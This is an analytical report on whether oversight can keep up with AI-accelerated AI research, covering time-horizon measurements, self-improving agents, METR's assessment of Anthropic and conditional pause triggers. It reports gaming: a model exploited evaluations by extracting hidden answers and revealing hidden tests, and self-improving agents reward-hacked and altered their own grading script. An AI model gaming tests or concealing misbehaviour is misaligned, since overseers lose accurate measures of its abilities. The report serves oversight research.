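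Safety work also grows with each generation of models. More powerful models have required stronger safeguards and more difficult risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A fault that the safety team misses may also affect later models. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system with a role in AI research could "poison" the development of its successors.

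### Gradual progress is enough

None of this requires a sudden leap in capability. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. In their notation, the gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

and it widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, however smooth the growth. They caution that no common scale exists for the two quantities, so the formula is a way to organise the question and cannot give a measurement.

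Code review is one case where development and oversight can be measured in the same unit, changes per day. Suppose AI agents produce 50 changes a day, and that number doubles every four months. Reviewers can check 100 changes a day properly, and better tools double that number every six months. After a year both figures reach 400, and from then on some changes go unread. If the agents' output doubles every two months instead, it catches up with the reviewers in three months. Doubling the growth rate of the agents' output cuts the reviewers' time to a quarter because that time depends on the difference between the two growth rates.

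Even if overseers take longer to respond to a model's new behaviour than developers take to build the next model, the gap between oversight and development may not be widening. Existing restrictions may already cover that behaviour, and a company can postpone deployment. But a gap that stays the same may have been unsafe from the start.

Companies could also agree to delay development until oversight catches up. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each lab commit not to pass certain capability limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If companies kept to such a rule, slow oversight would delay progress instead of reducing safety.

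### Could oversight speed up too?

The weakest assumption in the table is that a response always takes 16 weeks. If AI sped up every stage of the response as much as it sped up development, the response would take eight weeks if capability doubled every two months, and four weeks if it doubled every month. Overseers would have fewer days to act, but in every case capability would double 0.9 times before the measure took effect.

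Amdahl's law also applies to the response, which makes this hard to achieve. AI seems best suited to help with detection and assessment, which take six of the 16 weeks. If both became instantaneous, the other ten weeks would remain, and the response would be only 1.6 times as fast. If development sped up by more than that, overseers would fall further behind. If capability doubled every month, it would still grow nearly fivefold in the ten weeks before the measure took effect.

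Something similar has already happened in computer security. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The bottleneck then moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Chan and colleagues are fairly hopeful about computer security, but they also note that human organisations may slow defenders down.

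Deciding in advance would help more. Suppose the parties have already agreed what to do if a certain problem appears, and AI cuts detection and assessment to a tenth of the time they took before. The response then takes 4.6 weeks, nearly all of it enforcement. If capability doubles every month, it doubles about 1.1 times during the response, not much more than in the slowest case in the table. Chan and colleagues recommend preparations including emergency plans for extreme AI progress and the careful use of AI in government work.

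The calculation also assumes that people can trust the AI systems helping them. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and say that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. Safety research may also be harder to speed up than capability research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues explain that safety is harder to measure, since a system that hides its misbehaviour can appear to have improved. They add that AI could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but a company might use the time to advance capabilities instead.

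So the assumption of a fixed response time is too pessimistic for a company overseeing its own agents, which it can monitor automatically and stop without asking anyone. It is more realistic for a government, which may learn of a new model months after the developer began using it and must then follow legal procedures to reach a decision. Evidence about companies may improve, because one of three indicators in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how well people oversee AI agents' actions. Comparing this indicator with the pace of development over several generations of models would show whether oversight is keeping up.

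### Legislatures and other slow institutions

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He adds that governments are often slow for good reason, because they hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

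If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 500-fold in the three years a law might take. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, it would have grown about 35-fold, so ordinary legislation was already too slow to keep up before the recent acceleration. Further acceleration matters more for responses that take weeks, such as an emergency order or a company's decision to withdraw a model.

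Amodei worries that the policies now under way are at least a year out of step with AI. This is the judgement of someone who heads a company that is helping to set the pace. But he also cites the Collingridge dilemma as a reason against acting very early. People often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected AI to create risks from biological weapons and from systems acting on their own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Its voluntary safety policy showed the difficulty. With a fixed list of requirements, he writes, minor items can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list.

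Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. He proposed mandatory outside testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and proposed letting the government block models that fail. Stricter measures could follow if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole. This sequence avoids badly aimed rules, but it works only if governments pass each new stage before the danger it addresses arrives. Amodei's own description of Congress gives little reason to expect that, unless legislators authorise the later measures in advance.

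He sees the opposite risk in medicine, where slow review could hold back the benefits of AI. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulatory review, and large numbers of AI-designed candidates would overload the process. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that they can switch as soon as the simulations work.

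Slow institutions also limit what powerful people and organisations can do. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can vastly outthink and outperform the others. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who feared this might attack first. People with secret access to a frontier system could use it to persuade key decision-makers. Over a longer period, automating government work would let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Legal and physical safeguards against such abuses can take years to establish.

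Chan and colleagues stress that these effects are uncertain. AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technology even if AI became superhuman at everything. If capabilities spread quickly, rivals could continue to keep one another in check. The case for starting early is strongest for those of these safeguards that take years to build and would have few downsides if the acceleration never comes.

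### Whether new ideas hold back the pace

Liang argues that AI can speed up research only so much. In his model, AI can take over routine work, but the new ideas that connect one stage of research to the next must come in sequence, because each depends on understanding the results of the last. Adding more agents does not speed up this part of the work. If a tenth of scientific work consists of such ideas, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to tenfold. Liang concludes that a misaligned AI could not rapidly develop new capabilities and that there would be warning signs.

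A tenfold speed-up would still produce three years of progress at today's pace during a 16-week response. And the limit applies only to adding agents, not to making each one think faster. Liang concedes that a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could work through a year of sequential ideas in a few days. Far more ideas would then arrive during the weeks overseers need to respond.

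The model also assumes that people supply the goals and that AI systems do not learn while carrying out a task. Liang considers learning during a task the most likely way for the model to fail. In his simulations, human effort rises in proportion to the size of the task, but this result follows from the assumptions and so does not test them. In April 2026, the month after his paper, Anthropic described Claude agents that designed every experiment in a project on an open safety problem and shared their findings as they worked in parallel. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The project suggests that AI can generate useful new approaches in parallel when it has a clear score to work towards, but it is weaker evidence about research without one.

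Part of Liang's argument adds to the worry about oversight. He argues that the effort of checking AI's work grows in proportion to how much it produces, unless a computer can do the checking. He expects nothing comparable to slow the use of existing knowledge. Using known cyberattack methods or known biology requires few new ideas, so AI could become much more dangerous in those areas without a research breakthrough to serve as a warning.

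## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Experiments can test how much AI research an AI system can do without help. In each one, people decide some things in advance, such as the problem, the scoring method and the budget, and leave the rest to the system. So far, AI systems have done best in experiments where people decided the most in advance.

### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

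A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the starting code ran at less than 2% of its achievable speed. Production code presumably has much less room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the test was the same for all of them. It is harder to compare the models with people, because the human figure covers at most a day's work, and someone with a month might achieve well over a 4-fold speed-up.

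The April 2026 safety project, in which Claude agents designed their own experiments, left more of the work to AI. The agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, which is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score runs from a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, to a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers:

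share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute.

If the researchers worked 40-hour weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, so they may have done better partly by trying more things. That hardly weakens the result as evidence of faster research, because a company can buy such hours for a little over $20 each. A more serious limit is that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that suited the particular models in the experiment, which is a risk whenever a system can check its score repeatedly.

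To test judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the work off course. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It chose the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

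The researcher had gone wrong at all of these moments, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. As a check, Anthropic ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher is wrong and 20% when the researcher is right, it would make the better choice more often than not only if researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of such moments.

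That sum is rough. The 20% describes the models as a group, so the best one might do better. With only 129 moments, the 64% could be off by about eight points either way. The judge was itself a Claude model. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure, since both models were tested on the same moments.

### METR's time horizons

Anthropic writes and grades its own tests. METR, which works outside the companies, compares models from many developers by their time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the work, and the average time of those who succeed becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

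p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the horizon for 80% success, which would be a quarter of the 50% horizon if b were 1.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed success on the rest. The human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced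 employee who knew the project might need much less time.

Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but marked all readings above 16 hours as unreliable because its test had too few harder tasks.

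*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on November 20 and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the newest horizon at about one working week, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), somewhat shorter than the 131 days Tadepalli used.

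The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week (40 hours) could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Overseers who want to know how far capability will grow while they respond mainly need the doubling time. Even that could be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

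A tenfold rise in the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the jump from four minutes to an hour and a half between March 2024 and early 2025 falls within that easier range, so it probably overstates that year's progress. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily again, so this effect does not explain the later growth.

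Cheating by models makes their abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which it had exploited the test. In one task it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. An ordinary evaluation already takes one to two weeks or more, and separating honest successes from dishonest ones makes it take longer to learn what a new model can do.

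Horizons also look much shorter on real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which would leave overseers more time than METR's trend suggests.

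A smaller test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike these tests, other experiments have the AI system work on itself, usually on its harness, the code around a model that controls its prompts, memory and tools. The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) relies on testing instead. It starts with a single coding agent, which edits its own code to produce a new version. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and keeps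 an archive of earlier versions as starting points for further changes.

The agent can change how it carries out tasks and how it edits itself, but people set the benchmark and the exploration process, which governs how the archive grows. The designers reason that because rewriting an agent is a coding task, an agent that is better at coding should also be better at improving itself. This may not hold, because the best agent at a given moment will not necessarily produce the strongest descendants, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026).

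Later systems differ in how much of the system can change. *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) compares several. One, Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, passes on accepted changes and their history but keeps the improvement procedure fixed. Another, Hyperagents, also lets an agent revise the instructions used to propose its successor.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system that improves agents for AI research. They work at Weco AI, which develops such agents. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of other agents within a fixed budget. The system keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's results on hidden data beat the best so far.

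In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs kept only two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of these involved weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting those tasks.

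People fixed the language models, the tasks, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite. Within those limits, the changes were the kind an experienced engineer might make. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring draft, while the final one pursued several approaches and switched when progress stalled. The original also put its entire history into each prompt, but the final agent used short summaries, which made prompts about 50 times smaller on two benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts.

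Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving the intended goal. The rate fell from 55% to 32%, although the system had not selected for a lower rate. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39%, but with only 38 test cases, the difference between 39% and 32% is about three cases.

Other findings are more worrying for oversight. The developers call the new agents difficult to interpret and cannot tell which parts produce the gains. A rule meant to avoid picking high scores that were due to luck never changed the agent's choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that had been crashing whenever any test failed. The repair was legitimate, but it meant that the loop had altered part of the system that grades its own agents.

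### Whether the gains compound

During the main AIDE² run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting. The inner agent became better at research, but it was not yet in charge of improving anything. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey and roadmap from November, make this distinction central. They describe each round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

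X is whatever the system changes, such as its model or harness, and k is the version number. Φ is the feedback on how well the current version works. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. X can get better for many rounds even if the improver stays the same. In that case, research effort in the growth equation would stay constant while the software improved, and progress would at best remain steady.

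In their roadmap, Liu and colleagues caution that an improvement in one round does not guarantee another in the next, and that a series of better agents does not show that the ability to produce further improvements has grown. Gains can also disappear if a new change interferes with an older one, and noisy or biased feedback can steer the system towards changes that don't address its real weaknesses.

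*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test. A system achieves "recursive gain" if it helps build a new system that is better at the next round of improvement, either because the new system needs less work for a step of similar size or because it makes more progress with the same resources. These gains count as recursive self-improvement only if they continue along a chain of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

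Srikanth and colleagues tested one link of such a chain in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent from the first half of their run in charge of the rewriting and, for comparison, gave the same job to the engineers' agent. Each agent did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were almost identical, 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the engineers' agent. This could mean that it was more efficient at making improvements, but the runs varied too much to tell.

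The six runs together had three times as many steps as the main run, and the researchers said that reaching stronger conclusions would be prohibitively expensive. Testing a chain of several generations would require a comparison like this for every link. The main run gives only indirect evidence. Its seventh accepted rewrite came at step 85 of 99, so the loop had not clearly run out of improvements, but accepted rewrites did not become more frequent over time. None of these systems trained a new frontier model, which is the slower and more expensive loop that companies are trying to speed up.

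### Choosing the problem

A test with a set task cannot show whether an AI system would have picked a worthwhile problem, because the task's writer has already picked one. In its November update, METR tried to get closer to testing that judgement by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers scored. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

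These results fit Salvaggio's objection that skill at tasks a computer can mark need not carry over to tasks it cannot. They are also harder to build on than a time horizon, because experts have to read every answer and may disagree about what is useful. It may also take months of work to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

That delay makes judgement hard to train, which may keep people involved in the research for longer. It also makes improvements in judgement hard to detect. If a new model became good at choosing research directions, outside evaluators might need months of results to confirm it, while the company that built the model could use it immediately.

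## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Most of what the public knows about AI and its risks comes from the companies themselves (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). In autumn 2026 METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. No outsider had measured the pace of improvement inside a frontier company so directly, but Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the relevant evidence.

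### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

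*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although it could refuse individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try them. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. Dating models by internal use puts them all on one timeline, whereas a chart of public releases places a model too late if staff had already used it for months and omits any model the company never sells.

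METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions.

### Twice as fast, within a wide range

To measure the pace, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The speed-up is a ratio of two slopes:

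speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR's main analysis estimates that the latest year contained 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include.

Other choices affect the estimate more. An index that merges many benchmarks needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and stretching the top of the scale makes recent gains look bigger. When METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for this drop. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been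 too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the wider comparison could be misleading. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, meaning that the best models get few questions wrong.

Most of the team estimated a speed-up of about 2x for well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The team based its judgement on more than the benchmarks.

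The newsletter author Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent unreleased models weakened that argument by raising Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A steeper trend would keep reducing the time available to overseers, rather than reducing it once as a single jump would.

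### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share.

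If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as guessed, then without AI the company would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. Its AI R&D acceleration, which compares its pace to what it would be with no help from AI, would be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. This doesn't count whatever AI already contributed before October 2025.

Brinsa recounts one researcher's description of how researchers skipped some experiments when testing an idea took a day or two of coding. With AI, they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs of this. So METR measured acceleration in work that people still take part in.

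nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, offers a different explanation. Scores at the frontier of the public Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the first break, because agents were not good enough then. The second may be the same gain from reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year late.

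This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up. Later data could in principle show which explanation is right, because a one-time improvement in training should leave the pace at its new level, whereas growing help from AI should raise it further. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the break. But Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a straight line would not rule AI out, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so holding a doubled pace takes more and more help. One year of noisy scores cannot separate these explanations, which makes METR's other evidence important.

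### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR wrote that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The published evidence is weaker than the unpublished evidence. The published benchmark analysis is consistent with a speed-up anywhere from negligible to nearly threefold, and the unpublished evidence is part of why most of the project team settled on an estimate near twofold. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also unpublished, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the full version.

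Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the question on which the growth models disagree most. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anyone who believes a shortage of compute for experiments will stop the loop would want to see how METR reached that finding.

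METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would not have ended the argument, but other experts could have tested those interpretations. METR said the public currently has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious because a detailed account of what makes research faster could intensify the race that worries METR. That is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a regulator or a second evaluator could still see it under confidentiality. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the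 full version.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold has two conditions in the version in force since July 2026. Overall capabilities must be progressing, or the company must expect them to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

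Anthropic treats this as a potential early warning of a much larger danger. That danger is a compounding process equivalent to scaling up AI at least a thousandfold within a year, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Reaching the threshold does not oblige the company to stop, but the policy lists security and monitoring work that Anthropic plans to have finished by then.

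In April 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks) that it was "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its August risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version that was less definite. In Brinsa's account, that version put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

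In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed it.

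Anthropic's public statement in August may have been literally correct, since 1.97 is below 2, but no available method can distinguish the two figures. Treating the interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 as a bell curve on a ratio scale gives a little under a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. The statement's wording hid this uncertainty, which Anthropic had expressed in its private report.

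Part of the dispute is about definitions, so better data would not settle all of it. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR compared it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so a comparison with its fastest earlier period could give a lower figure. The role AI must play is also open to interpretation. If the total pace must double and AI must plausibly be the main cause, METR's central figures meet the test. If AI's contribution alone must double the pace, they fall short, because AI's 80% share of the increase brings the pace only to 1.8 times the old one. In August, Anthropic instead compared its pace with what it would be without AI, a ratio of about 1.7 on METR's figures. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did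 not believe this ratio had reached two.

### What this means for a pause with a trigger

A conditional pause requires someone to establish that its trigger has occurred, which can take months. METR published its verdict 16 weeks after July 15, the date the risk report covers. In the earlier example of a regulator's response, 16 weeks was enough time to go from detecting a problem to enforcing a limit. In this case, after 16 weeks there was only an outside opinion that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, and even that depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

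In a pause rule, the burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a pause starts when development is twice as fast as before, and estimates of the speed-up are about as precise as METR's. If the rule requires 95% confidence that the speed-up exceeds 2, the pause starts only when the central estimate reaches about 2.6. If work can continue only with 95% confidence that the speed-up is below 2, the pause starts at a central estimate of about 1.5. Anthropic's private estimate of just under 2 lies between these values, so only the second version of the rule would already have stopped work in July.

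When a result is unclear, a company's interests can also influence how it judges that result. Anthropic chose the indicators and decided whether it had crossed the threshold, in the months before a share sale that could be the largest ever. Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or otherwise get around it if its model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to loosen a rule, since a rule that can never be loosened will be lax from the start, but he wants a much stronger justification when the rule is about to take effect.

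A workable trigger would therefore specify the measure, the comparison period and what happens by default when the evidence is unclear. It would also give the decision to someone outside the company who can see the unredacted data. Setting the trigger well below the danger point would leave time for measurement, which takes months.

A trigger can also be set too early. An automatic halt at a speed-up of two would have stopped work on the July models, which both METR and Anthropic judged to pose a low risk. A threshold like this is better suited to starting preparations that take months, with a halt reserved for a second threshold that requires stronger evidence. That arrangement fails if the acceleration reaches the second threshold before the preparations are complete.

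### From lines of code to research output

Anthropic says that Claude writes 80% of its code and that the amount of code per engineer has risen eightfold. As Tom's Hardware noted, nobody has audited these figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. The 80% figure doesn't measure how much time Claude saved. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

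Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Other people at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Researchers also think, write and talk to each other, so more code raises only part of their output. In his simplest model

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in what a researcher achieves overall. With β at one half, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

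The estimate of researcher output hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If code is a poor replacement, people spend less time coding once it becomes easy, so they must code about 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, people code nearly all day, and coding 4.2 times as fast is enough for the same rise. Researcher output rises to 2.75 times its old level in one case and 3.07 times in the other. Kwa therefore prefers to measure how much code people produce instead of how much faster they produce it.

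The quality of the code affects the answer more. In an early-2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. The next step, from researchers to research, uses a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It raises the gain in labour to the power of 0.55, because the rest of research depends on compute. Together they give:

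| | Code at face value | Code 1.83 times as wordy |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.4 |
| Researcher output | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of research and development | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. People at METR now have AI write things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Allowing for such effects, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which by the same formula speeds up research and development by a factor of about 1.7. The estimate leaves out any help with tasks other than coding. His figures, from mid-2026, are fairly close to the estimate of just under two in Anthropic's private report.

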